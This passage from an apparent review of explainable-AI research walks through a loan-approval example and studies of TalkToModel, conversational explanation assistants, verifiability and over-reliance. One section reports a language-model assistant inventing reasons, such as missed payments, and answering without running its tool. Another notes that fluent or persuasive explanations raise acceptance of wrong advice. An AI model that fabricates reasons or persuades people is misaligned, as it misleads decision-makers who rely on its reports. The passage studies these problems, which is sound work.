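Suppose a second applicant earns 50, has a debt ratio of 35% and has been in his job for 1 year. The loan model gives him −0.2 and recommends refusal. On the distance scale from the previous section, the closest counterfactual is a debt ratio of 32.5%. The officer could also try some changes herself:

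| Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 1 | −0.20 | Refuse |
| 50 | 32% | 1 | +0.04 | Approve |
| 55 | 35% | 1 | +0.05 | Approve |
| 50 | 35% | 2 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 48 | 32% | 1 | −0.06 | Refuse |
| 80 | 50% | 1 | +0.10 | Approve |

The first two rows show that three points of debt change the score by 0.24, or 0.08 per point, which puts the boundary at 32.5% if the effect is steady. The officer has found the counterfactual herself and also knows how fast the score changes with debt. The next two rows show that a higher income or another year in the job would also have been enough, so the refusal doesn't depend on debt alone. The fifth shows that approval at 32% is fragile, because lowering income by 2 reverses it. A single counterfactual would have given her only one point on the boundary.

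A fixed display could give the officer some of this information with no effort on their part by listing three counterfactuals: debt 32.5%, income 54, or 2 years in the job. *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023) reports a lab study with a loan scenario in which several counterfactual examples improved non-experts' understanding compared with one. Letting users enter their own values is easiest to justify when they have a question the designer could not have anticipated, as with the signed contract.

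What the officer learns also depends on which changes she tries. Suppose she believes the model refuses people because of high debt, and tests this by lowering the second applicant's ratio to 34%, 33%, 32% and 30%. The scores are −0.12, −0.04, +0.04 and +0.20, as she expected. But they also fit a much cruder rule, that the model refuses everyone with debt above 32.5%. To find out that this rule is false, she has to try a case where the rule predicts refusal but the model might approve, such as the last row of the table, where debt is 50% and income is 80.

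If she only lowered the debt ratio, she would also miss any abrupt change in the score above the current ratio. In the version of the model with an extra deduction for applicants who have a debt ratio above 40% and less than two years in the job, raising this applicant's ratio from 40% to 41% lowers the score by 1.08 instead of 0.08.

Trying every combination of feature values is impractical. With five values per feature, three features make 125 combinations and eleven make nearly 49 million. Bove identifies the lack of guidance in the design of exploration tools as a problem for non-expert users. A tool could help the officer test her belief by suggesting one change that should leave the answer the same and one that should reverse it.

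### Searching past cases

Changing inputs teaches the officer only about the model. Approval at a debt ratio of 32% does not show that the applicant would repay. Searching past loans can provide evidence about repayment if the records include it. The officer might search for borrowers with debt ratios between 30% and 40% and less than two years in the job, and count how many repaid. Pathologists have used a tool of this type to search past tissue images by criteria they set themselves.

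Users who set their own criteria can also easily find support for a decision they have already made. Suppose the search returns 40 borrowers, of whom 30 repaid. An officer inclined to refuse could narrow the criteria until four borrowers remain, three of whom defaulted. Each filter may look reasonable, but four cases are weak evidence, especially if she stopped narrowing when she liked the result. The search also leaves out people the bank turned down, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

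### Changing the explanation or changing the model

Some tools let users control how the software computes a counterfactual. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets users weight or exclude features before the software generates a new set of counterfactuals. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that lets users add and withdraw constraints, restrict the explanation to features of interest, and change the distance measure.

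For the second applicant, the closest counterfactual is a debt ratio of 32.5%, at a distance of 0.31. If he cannot pay down his debt, the officer can exclude that feature, and the software returns the next closest change, 2 years in the job, at 0.33. If she excludes that as well, it returns an income of 54, at 0.40. Each exclusion gives her a more useful explanation but doesn't change the model. When she excludes debt, the search holds it at 35%, where it still takes 2.8 off his score.

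Users can also change the model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes users who inspect explanations from users who correct them. Its examples of correction include CAIPI, in which users correct labels and respond to wrong explanations, and EluciDebug, in which they re-weight features. Kölmel and colleagues call this interactive machine learning and note that its users are typically data scientists or other experts who help to train the system. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) survey the field in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*.

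The two activities can look alike on the screen. If a slider halves the weight of debt in the counterfactual search, the second applicant's score stays at −0.2. If it halves the weight in the model, from 0.08 to 0.04, his score becomes +1.2, and later applicants' scores change too. An officer who thinks a factor is unfair might exclude it from the explanation and wrongly believe she has removed it from the decision.

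### How TalkToModel answers a question

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) argued that users should be able to follow up on an initial explanation, for instance by asking for more detail or naming a different foil. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that answers such questions about any classifier for tabular data.

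Suppose the officer types "What would the model recommend if his debt ratio were 32%?" A language model first translates the question into operations from a fixed list. Here it would select the applicant's record, set debt to 32, and request a prediction:

$$\text{filter}(\text{applicant}) \rightarrow \text{change}(\text{debt}, 32) \rightarrow \text{predict}$$

The language model can produce only operations on the list, with feature names that occur in the data, because the software gives every other continuation a probability of zero. The software can therefore run every translation, but a translation may not match the question. To train the language model, the system fills gaps in question templates with feature names and values from the data, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and operations. Two other operations retrieve the previous selection or the previous request,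 so users can ask follow-up questions such as "What if he earned 52?"

The system then runs the operations on the loan model and the data. "What if" questions require only a new prediction, and for questions about how to get a different answer it uses DiCE, the method for diverse counterfactuals. "Why" questions need a feature attribution, and several methods can supply one. TalkToModel computes LIME explanations with four neighbourhood widths, along with SHAP values, and picks the most faithful by adding small random noise to the features that each explanation ranks highest:

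$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\big|$$

Here $m$ marks the features that receive noise, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise in trial $n$, and $N$ is 10,000. If an explanation has ranked the features correctly, adding noise to its top features should change the output a lot. The system adds up this score for the top feature, the top two and so on, and chooses the explanation with the highest total. The user no longer has to set LIME's neighbourhood width, but because the noise is small, explanations that describe the model's behaviour very close to the case score better.

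Finally, the software inserts the results into prewritten sentences. In an example about diabetes, the user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. The software restates those conditions and shows that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2% to 69.9%. No language model writes this text, so it cannot contain an invented reason.

Slack and colleagues checked the list of operations against Liao, Gruen and Miller's question bank, and the list covered 30 of the 31 questions within the system's scope. Translating questions into operations was less reliable. Crowd workers rephrased test questions for three datasets, and the best language model produced exactly the right operations for 63.5% of the questions on credit, 66.4% on reoffending and 76.8% on diabetes. For questions that needed a combination of operations absent from the training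 data, the figures fell to 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%.

### The TalkToModel user study

The user study compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that had similar functions. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists, and 13 machine-learning practitioners with at least graduate-level training. Nearly all the healthcare workers had little or no experience of machine learning. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in a particular prediction.

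| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Practitioners: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Practitioners: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Healthcare workers answered about 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, with unanswered questions counted as failures. Nearly half of their dashboard errors came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. A larger share of healthcare workers (73.3%) than of practitioners (53.8%) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. One practitioner preferred to look at the data directly.

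These large differences show that typing a question is a much easier way to get a fact about a model than searching a dashboard. But the study supplied the questions, and each had a known answer. A doctor deciding whether to follow a diabetes prediction has to work out what to ask, and then judge whether the answer is a reason to doubt the advice. Participants made no such decisions, and the study didn't compare either tool with a short fixed explanation. The time saved is also measured against a slow dashboard. At 76 seconds a question, an officer who asked one question about each of forty applications would spend 51 minutes.

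### Language-model agents and their errors

TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate the question. Newer systems may also use one to choose the explanation method and write the answer. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes one such assistant, built with GPT-4 for a loan task with eleven features. Users can type any question, and the assistant matches it to one of five explanation tools, which cover feature attributions, counterfactuals, new inputs, the general effect of one feature, and the path through a decision tree. It then runs the tool and explains the output further in free text. The assistant makes an average of 13 calls to the language model per loan application. *ReasonX* relies on constraints that users state and withdraw, though it describes language models as promising for turning explanations into readable narratives.

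The assistant can misinterpret a question and give a correct answer to one the user didn't ask. Suppose the officer has just learned that the second applicant would be approved at a debt ratio of 32%, and types "What if he earned 52?" If she means to keep the ratio at 32%, the score is +0.14 and the model recommends approval. If she means to go back to his actual ratio of 35%, the score is −0.1 and the model recommends refusal.

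The assistant may also choose an unsuitable tool. If the officer asks "What is the main problem with this application?", an attribution against the average applicant gives 0 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.8 for years in the job, which points to his short time in the job. The closest counterfactual is a lower debt ratio, which points to debt. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and an officer who sees only one won't know that the answer depended on which tool the assistant chose.

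Even when the tool is suitable and its output is correct, the language model can add an invented reason when it puts that output into words. For example, it might mention missed payments when the loan model has no data on them. It might also answer from general knowledge about lending without running a tool. Free text can be persuasive even when it is accurate. He and colleagues found that the GPT-4 assistant made over-reliance worse, possibly because its fluent answers made the explanations seem more plausible.

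Developers can make these errors easier to spot. If the assistant restates the full case before answering ("income 52, debt 35%, 1 year in the job"), the officer can see whether it misread her. If it also names the tool and shows the tool's raw output beside the text, she can notice when the tool is unsuitable or its output doesn't support the stated reason. These additions only help if she reads them, which takes up some of the time the conversation was meant to save.

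## Theories of why one format should work better than another

Researchers have proposed four main theories of why one explanation format should improve decisions more than another. They concern the question the user has in mind, whether the user can check the AI's answer, how much effort checking takes, and how well the format suits the task. A rival theory holds that explanations make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right.

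### Contrastive questions

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people usually explain it by the spark alone. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defended the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. In a later paper, *Making a Difference*, he argues that which cause to give depends on the foil, the alternative the event is contrasted with. A drought can explain why India had a famine this year and not in other years. The government's failure to store food can explain why the famine struck India and not other countries. In both cases, the explanation is a cause present in one situation with no counterpart in the other.

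The loan model works the same way. The refused applicant, (40, 45, 1), differs from the approved applicant, (45, 24, 2), mainly in debt. But the model would also approve someone at (80, 45, 1), with a score of +0.5. That person has the same debt ratio as the refused applicant, so the whole difference between their scores comes from income.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought the idea of contrastive explanation to AI from philosophy and psychology. It argues that people who ask "why?" nearly always have a foil (an alternative outcome) in mind, and that a complete list of causes is too much for them to process. A contrastive answer can be much shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to mention that the animal has six legs, without describing its wings or eyes. On this account, an explanation that addresses the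 answer the user expected should work better than one that lists every factor. A counterfactual addresses that answer if the software picks the right foil, but a feature attribution measured against the average applicant often does not.

Miller also reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that suggests different formats for different contrasts. If the officer wonders why the system refused this applicant instead of approving her, a counterfactual answers that. If she wonders why it refused this applicant but approved another, she needs the two files side by side. If she wonders why it refused an applicant it approved last year, she needs last year's file. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every "why" question has an unstated foil, because people who are merely curious may want the full causal explanation. Their objection matters less for decision support, because they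 also observe that people typically ask contrastive questions when surprised, and advice the officer disagrees with surprises her.

The software still has to identify the foil. Miller concedes that users often don't state it and that asking them may be impractical. Assuming the foil is "anything else" doesn't help, because an answer would then have to include all the causes again. Lipton also leaves open what to do when the two cases differ in several relevant ways, as real cases nearly always do.

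Even if the software solved these problems, it would only explain why the model refused the applicant. An officer who expected approval and learns that debt made the difference knows where her judgment and the model's differ, but not which is right.

### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the advice. In their main example, an AI system claims that a route leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system draws its route, the user can trace the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the user rejects the route and solves the maze alone.

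This division of work can pay off even if the system is poor. Fok and Weld imagine a system that picks one of 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let users recognise a right answer with certainty. A user who accepts the right answers and works out the rest alone has an expected accuracy of

$$a + h(1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the system's accuracy and $h$ is the user's. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone rises to 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time rises to 55%.

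Whether users can verify an answer depends on the task as well as the format. If a system says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the highlight proves the answer. If a system judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the highlight doesn't prove the answer, and it may reassure the user even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision, since an accurate account of how the system reached its answer may not help anyone check it.

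Fok and Weld tested the idea against published results by listing 29 combinations of study and task. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the recommendation and a confidence score produced a gain even without an explanation. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

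Explanations that only describe the model's reasoning can expose an error, such as a lung diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. A system can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review, and it can also be right for a bad reason. If a doctor rejects a pneumonia diagnosis because the software highlighted a metal marker, she makes a mistake if the patient has pneumonia anyway. To avoid that mistake, she has to read the X-ray from scratch, so the software has saved her no time.

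The account is discouraging for loan decisions, because nobody can verify today whether an applicant will repay over five years. Repayment depends partly on future events. An officer can check parts of the case, such as whether the recorded income matches a payslip, but no explanation format can prove the recommendation right. Fok and Weld suggest that interactive explanations, or evidence for and against each option in place of a recommendation, could help with harder tasks. They warn, though, that interactive explanations take more time and effort and can reinforce users' biases.

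In a small study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI system's help. Feature-based explanations led participants to over-rely on the system. They over-relied less when they instead saw two similar training cases, each with the system's prediction and the correct answer, and they and the system together did better than either alone. Two similar cases cannot establish the answer to a new one, but they can show that the system gets such cases wrong. Participants overrode the system when they had a strong view of the outcome, when the explanation conflicted with what they knew about the features, or when they saw a sign that the system was unreliable.

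Fok and Weld could reply that the examples partly verified the advice, since they describe verification as a matter of degree. But if any clue that the system is unreliable counts as verification, the theory is very hard to refute. The study is too small to settle this, and most participants had experience with machine learning.

### Weighing effort against benefit

Users may not bother to verify an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether to engage with a task or simply accept the advice, and that they engage when a correct answer is worth the effort. This would explain why so many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. If a system estimates the fat or calories in a meal and lists the ingredients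 as its explanation, checking the list takes about as much work as estimating unaided. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was the path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Participants received feedback during practice but not in the main part of the experiment.

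| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, and a highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not clearly in small or medium ones |
| A path highlighted on the maze or written as "left, up, right" | 340, half of them from the experiment above | Over-reliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
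| How obvious the path made an error | 286, of whom 31 were new | Over-reliance was 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |

The fifth experiment measured how much an explanation was worth to its 76 participants. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the system's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with the path shown as well. The software adjusted the lower offer after each choice. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

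The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one but worked no better than giving no explanation. This is strong evidence that the effort of using an explanation matters, and conversational tools that answer in paragraphs may have the same problem. The bonus experiment most directly supports the idea that people choose whether to use an explanation, because the size of the bonus changed only what participants gained from a correct answer. The 0% result comes from only 15 people.

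Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't, and they suggested afterwards that these mazes may not have been hard enough. They also expected the path's effect in the largest mazes to depend on how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, but found no such relationship. The theory is too easy to defend against failures like these, because someone can always say that an explanation that didn't work hadn't reduced the effort enough.

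A more serious problem is that checking was unusually reliable in the mazes. A wrong answer always came with a visibly broken path, whereas a wrong loan recommendation can come with a reasonable attribution. Participants had also learned from practice that the system made mistakes, but a loan officer may wait years to find out which recommendations were wrong, so she has little basis for judging whether a check is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to high-stakes work, imperfect explanations or decisions with uncertain outcomes.

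### A worked cost example

The same reasoning gives a rough way to compare a short fixed explanation with a tool that takes longer to use. Suppose that a wrong decision costs a bank as much as 100 minutes of an officer's time. A summary takes 0.5 minutes to read and exposes 10% of the AI system's errors, while a search tool takes 5 minutes and exposes 60%. If the officer corrects every error she finds, the net gain per case is

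$$G = p \times d \times L - t$$

where $p$ is the share of cases in which the system is wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that the explanation exposes, $L$ the cost of an error in minutes, and $t$ the time the explanation takes.

| | System wrong in 15% of cases | System wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 minute | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 minutes |
| Search tool | 9 − 5 = 4 minutes | 3 − 5 = −2 minutes |

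The search tool is better when the system is wrong in more than 9% of cases, and the summary is better between 5% and 9%. Below 5%, neither is worth the time. The stakes matter as much as the error rate. Even if the system is wrong in only 5% of cases, the search tool is better when an error wastes more than 180 minutes.

The formula leaves out correct advice that the officer rejects because of something she found. If the system is wrong in 15% of cases and right in 85%, she loses 0.85 minutes per case for each percentage point of correct advice she rejects. The search tool's 3-minute lead over the summary disappears if she rejects about 3.5% of correct advice when searching and none when reading the summary. This could easily happen if she searches until she finds a reason to disagree.

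It also leaves out learning. If practice cuts a search to 3 minutes, the 2-minute loss at the 5% error rate falls to zero. An officer who searches often may learn which kinds of application the system gets wrong, which would help her with cases she doesn't search.

The biggest omission is that the officer doesn't have to search every case. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and 4 of those errors are among 20 cases that look doubtful. The error rate in the doubtful group is 20%, so each search there saves 12 minutes on average and takes 5, a net gain of 7 minutes. Searching only those 20 cases gains 140 minutes, or 1.4 minutes per case across all 100, whereas searching every case loses 2 minutes per case.

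This depends on a good signal of doubt and on the search tool still working on difficult cases. In the census-income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, the cases where the AI system was unsure were also hard for people. If the search tool exposed only 30% of the errors in the doubtful group, the gain would fall to 0.2 minutes per case.

### Cognitive fit

Checking is also easier when an explanation presents information in the form the task requires. For example, a timetable is better than a graph for finding when a train leaves, but a graph is better for seeing whether trains have become less punctual. According to cognitive fit theory, which Haag traces to a 1991 paper by Vessey, people build a mental picture of a problem from both the task and the way the information is presented. If the presentation doesn't match the task, people have to convert the information in their heads, which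 takes effort and can cause mistakes.

The best format should depend on the task. A loan officer who has to tell an applicant how to qualify needs a counterfactual, which shows a change that would reverse the decision. Past cases with known outcomes are better for estimating the chance of repayment, because a counterfactual describes only the model.

Haag's meta-analysis found that explanation type alone had no significant effect on how much explanations changed task performance. This is evidence against one format being generally superior, but not against cognitive fit theory, which holds that the best format depends on the task. If counterfactuals helped with some tasks and examples with others, their averages across all tasks could be the same. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to vary both the task and the format and state in advance which formats fit which tasks.

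Predicting which format will suit a task is difficult because researchers have to know what mental operation the task requires, and deciding whether to accept advice may require several. A loan officer might check a fact, recall similar borrowers and estimate a risk within the same minute, and each would call for a different format. Interactive tools could let her switch between formats, but she would have to recognise which one she needs.

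### Explanations as persuasion

An explanation may also change people's decisions without giving them useful information. People tend to assume that someone who can give reasons is competent, and they may assume the same of software. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take a system's explainability as a sign that they can trust it. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which merely showing an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Miller notes that a designer who wants to build trust may prefer a convincing explanation to the true one.

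If explanations mainly persuade, they should raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, and the most fluent formats should raise it most. Interactive explanations could be especially risky. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, propose that a system that explains itself in natural conversation seems more human, which affects whether users think it is trying to help or persuade them. The GPT-4 loan assistant that made over-reliance worse is consistent with this account, but this one result doesn't show whether the fluent text was the cause.

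The maze experiments are hard to reconcile with the theory that explanations generally increase over-reliance by persuading people. Written paths didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and highlighted paths reduced it in the largest mazes. But a list of turns is not very persuasive, and anyone can check the answer to a maze. Persuasion probably has more influence on decisions such as loans, where users can't check the answer and have to judge it mostly by how convincing the reasons sound.

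In the earlier example, the summary exposed some of the system's errors, but a persuasive summary could hide them. Suppose that, out of every 100 wrong recommendations, it leads the officer to accept 5 that she would otherwise have rejected. If the system is wrong in 15% of cases, she loses 0.75 minutes per case from these errors and 0.5 minutes from reading the summary. If the summary also leads her to accept 2 more of every 100 right recommendations, she gains 1.7 minutes per case, for a net gain of 0.45 minutes. With a system that is wrong half the time, she would have a net loss of 2 minutes per case from the same summary.

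## Experiments and meta-analyses comparing fixed formats

An experiment has to report how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice to show whether a format helps them check AI advice or only persuades them. Researchers have compared fixed formats directly on several tasks, but some measured only understanding or final accuracy.

### Rules and examples in diabetes advice

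*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding and acceptance separately in two experiments with 45 people each. Participants, none of whom had diabetes, imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a dose of insulin. Each case listed three facts, such as the temperature, hours of sleep or planned exercise, and an AI system recommended a dose. One group saw only this advice. A second group also saw a rule, for example that the system advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal one above 30. A third group saw the advice with two past cases, such as a similar day when the same advice had proved correct and a much hotter day when a normal dose had been correct. The researchers expected rules to improve understanding and examples to make the advice more persuasive.

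In the experiment on understanding, participants reviewed 18 cases with the system's advice. They then predicted its advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that decided each one. Participants who had seen rules named the decisive factor more often than those who had seen examples or no explanation, while examples worked no better than no explanation. Neither format significantly improved predictions of the advice. Participants may have learned from the rules that temperature mattered without remembering the temperature at which the advice changed.

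People who saw rules also rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no explanation did. Across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007) and a weak one with correctly named factors (0.19), so they were a poor measure of what people had learned.

In the experiment on acceptance, the system was right in two-thirds of cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each practice case. The system's errors followed a pattern. For example, anyone planning more than 17 minutes of exercise needed a lower dose, but the system recommended one only above 20 minutes. A participant who saw the system's threshold and remembered the feedback could, in principle, have worked out when to overrule it.

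Participants followed the advice more often when it was explained with rules or examples than when it had no explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Accuracy would have risen if all the extra advice they followed had been right, so some of it was probably wrong. The evidence of persuasion is much stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect. The analysis for rules also excluded one participant who had followed only a third of the advice, and including that person would very likely make the result non-significant.

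### When similar cases help

Examples did much better in the think-aloud study of incomes and biographies by Chen and colleagues. Each of the 26 participants judged 16 cases alone and then saw them again with AI advice, half with a feature attribution and half with two similar past cases. The system was right on 62.5% of the cases. The counts for the two tasks add up as follows:

| | With attributions | With two similar cases |
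|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 130 of 208 (62.5%) | 148 of 208 (71%) |

The whole difference between the formats comes from cases where the advice was wrong. Participants who had been right on their own kept their answer against wrong advice in 24 of 38 cases (63%) with examples, but in only 13 of 31 (42%) with attributions. When participants had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to the correct answer slightly less often with examples (62%) than with attributions (71%). Overall accuracy when the advice was right was still no lower with examples, because participants shown attributions sometimes abandoned a correct answer that the system shared. This happened in 6 of 95 cases, usually because a participant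 disagreed with the weight of some feature, and never happened with examples.

Both past cases came with correct answers, so participants could see whether the system had been wrong about them. It had been wrong about both in 23 of the 78 cases where its current advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 where its advice was right. Participants answered 20 of those 23 cases correctly. In the other 55 cases of wrong advice, they were correct only 14 times (25%), close to the 21% with attributions. Most of the advantage therefore came from seeing the system's errors on similar cases.

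These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Thinking aloud may also have made participants read the explanations more carefully than usual. Still, the pattern suggests that the information included with past cases matters more than whether the cases are shown. Participants in the diabetes experiment saw only past advice that had proved correct, which could reassure them but could not warn them that the system might be wrong. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) showed participants three similar loan applications with the system's prediction for each, but not the correct decision. These examples had no measurable effect on accuracy or acceptance.

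A warning based on past errors would also be rarer with a more accurate system. If the system got 5% of past cases wrong, two wrong neighbours would seldom appear together unless its errors clustered in one kind of case. Chen and colleagues took the neighbours from the training data, on which a model usually makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. Designers would get a more accurate record of the system's errors by using past cases it had not trained on.

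Other experiments favour attributions. Chen and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found examples less effective than feature-based explanations at promoting appropriate reliance, though with a different kind of example and different tasks. According to Cau and Spano, Wang and Yin also compared nearest neighbours, counterfactuals and two feature-based formats on predictions of reoffending. When participants knew something about the subject, showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction met more of the three goals of understanding, awareness of uncertainty and trust calibration than the other formats did. In an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau, Spano and colleagues, when the system's confidence was high, people followed wrong advice more often with examples than with attributions or rules. Such disagreement is to be expected if some examples reveal the system's errors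 and others conceal them.

### Four formats in loan approval

The loan experiment by Cau and Spano compared more formats and had more participants than the others. It recruited 288 people online to approve or reject eight loan applications, each with eleven attributes, and paid them £0.12 for every correct decision. One group had no AI advice, another had advice with a confidence score, and four more had the same advice and score plus one type of explanation: three similar cases, a SHAP attribution, an anchor rule or three counterfactuals. The system's stated accuracy was 83%, but Cau and Spano chose the cases so that it was right on only five of the eight.

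Cau and Spano expected attributions to lead to the highest accuracy. Because they were testing five related hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01 for each. The p-values were 0.035 for attributions and 0.015 for counterfactuals, so neither met the threshold. They nevertheless state in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. In the journal version, they add that direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences in accuracy.

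An exploratory analysis gives more favorable results for counterfactuals. In a regression that separates right advice from wrong advice, counterfactuals have a coefficient of 0.87 for accuracy, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the advice is right. If wrong advice is the reference category, the two nearly cancel out for right advice, which would mean that participants rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Cau and Spano instead interpret the results as more reliance on right advice but possibly lower accuracy when the advice is right. These two claims cannot both be true in a yes-or-no task, where anyone who follows right advice makes the correct decision. The analysis came after the main tests and alongside several others, so another experiment would have to confirm the effect.

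The system's confidence had a much clearer influence than any explanation. Among participants who had AI advice, the share who followed it in each of the eight cases was:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 90%, 85% | 71%, 56%, 44% |
| Wrong advice | 85%, 73% | 72% |

On average, participants followed 69% of the right advice and 77% of the wrong advice. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, but would have been correct 62.5% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. This was partly due to the choice of cases. Two of the three wrong recommendations had high confidence, compared with two of the five right ones, so people who used confidence as a guide did badly. Following confidence would work better with a system whose confidence matches its accuracy. But none of the four formats in this experiment gave people a reliable way to notice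 that a confident recommendation was wrong.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) then combined data from the loan study and a similar hiring study, with 242 participants in total. It compared attributions for a single case with what it calls model-centric explanations, which were anchor rules in the loan study and summaries of the model's general behaviour in the hiring study. This grouping is questionable, since an anchor rule also explains a single case.

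The system's confidence was again the best predictor of decisions. When the advice was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and attributions multiplied them by 1.46. With a model-centric explanation, predicted accuracy was about 49% when confidence was low and 73% when it was high. With an attribution, it was about 59% and 81%. But this part of the analysis includes only right advice, where deciding correctly means accepting the recommendation, so a format that made people accept everything would have had an even larger effect.

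Cau and Spano report that when the AI gave wrong advice with low confidence, attributions reduced over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do. The result comes from only 133 decisions, and the percentages in the paper's text do not match its regression table. The larger loan experiment found no difference in accuracy between people who scored high and low on this trait.

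### Explanations that are easy to misread

Participants in the loan experiment found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than attributions. Some complained that the counterfactuals were unclear, and others that they could not trust them without knowing how the system worked. A bank that asked staff which format they understood best would probably choose attributions, although the accuracy results did not favour attributions over counterfactuals.

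Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which the explanations that people perceived as easy to understand were both more intelligible and more misleading. People also considered counterfactuals less understandable than feature importance. A bar chart of attributions seems to need no instructions, so readers may not notice when they draw a conclusion it doesn't support. In the loan model, debt has the longest bar for the refused applicant, but an average debt ratio would not get her approved.

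Several participants asked for information that their format did not contain. Some who saw attributions wanted to know why the features had those weights, and some who saw rules wanted the reasoning behind them. The diabetes experiment had a similar limitation, which van der Waa and colleagues suggest is why neither rules nor examples improved decisions. Both formats gave details about one recommendation but didn't explain why, say, exercise affects the need for insulin. A person who doesn't know this has little basis for judging whether the system's rule is good.

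### One attribution presented in three ways

People also have to read an explanation before it can help them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded how long 283 online participants spent on each decision. Participants predicted from grades, credits and family background whether a university student would drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI system's suggestion. Some saw no explanation. The rest saw which features mattered, shown either as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

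The median time for the final decision was 5.9 seconds. Participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4 times as long with text. They spent about half as long when the system agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. In one test, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The system had agreed with everyone's first answer in that test, so participants had little reason to read on.

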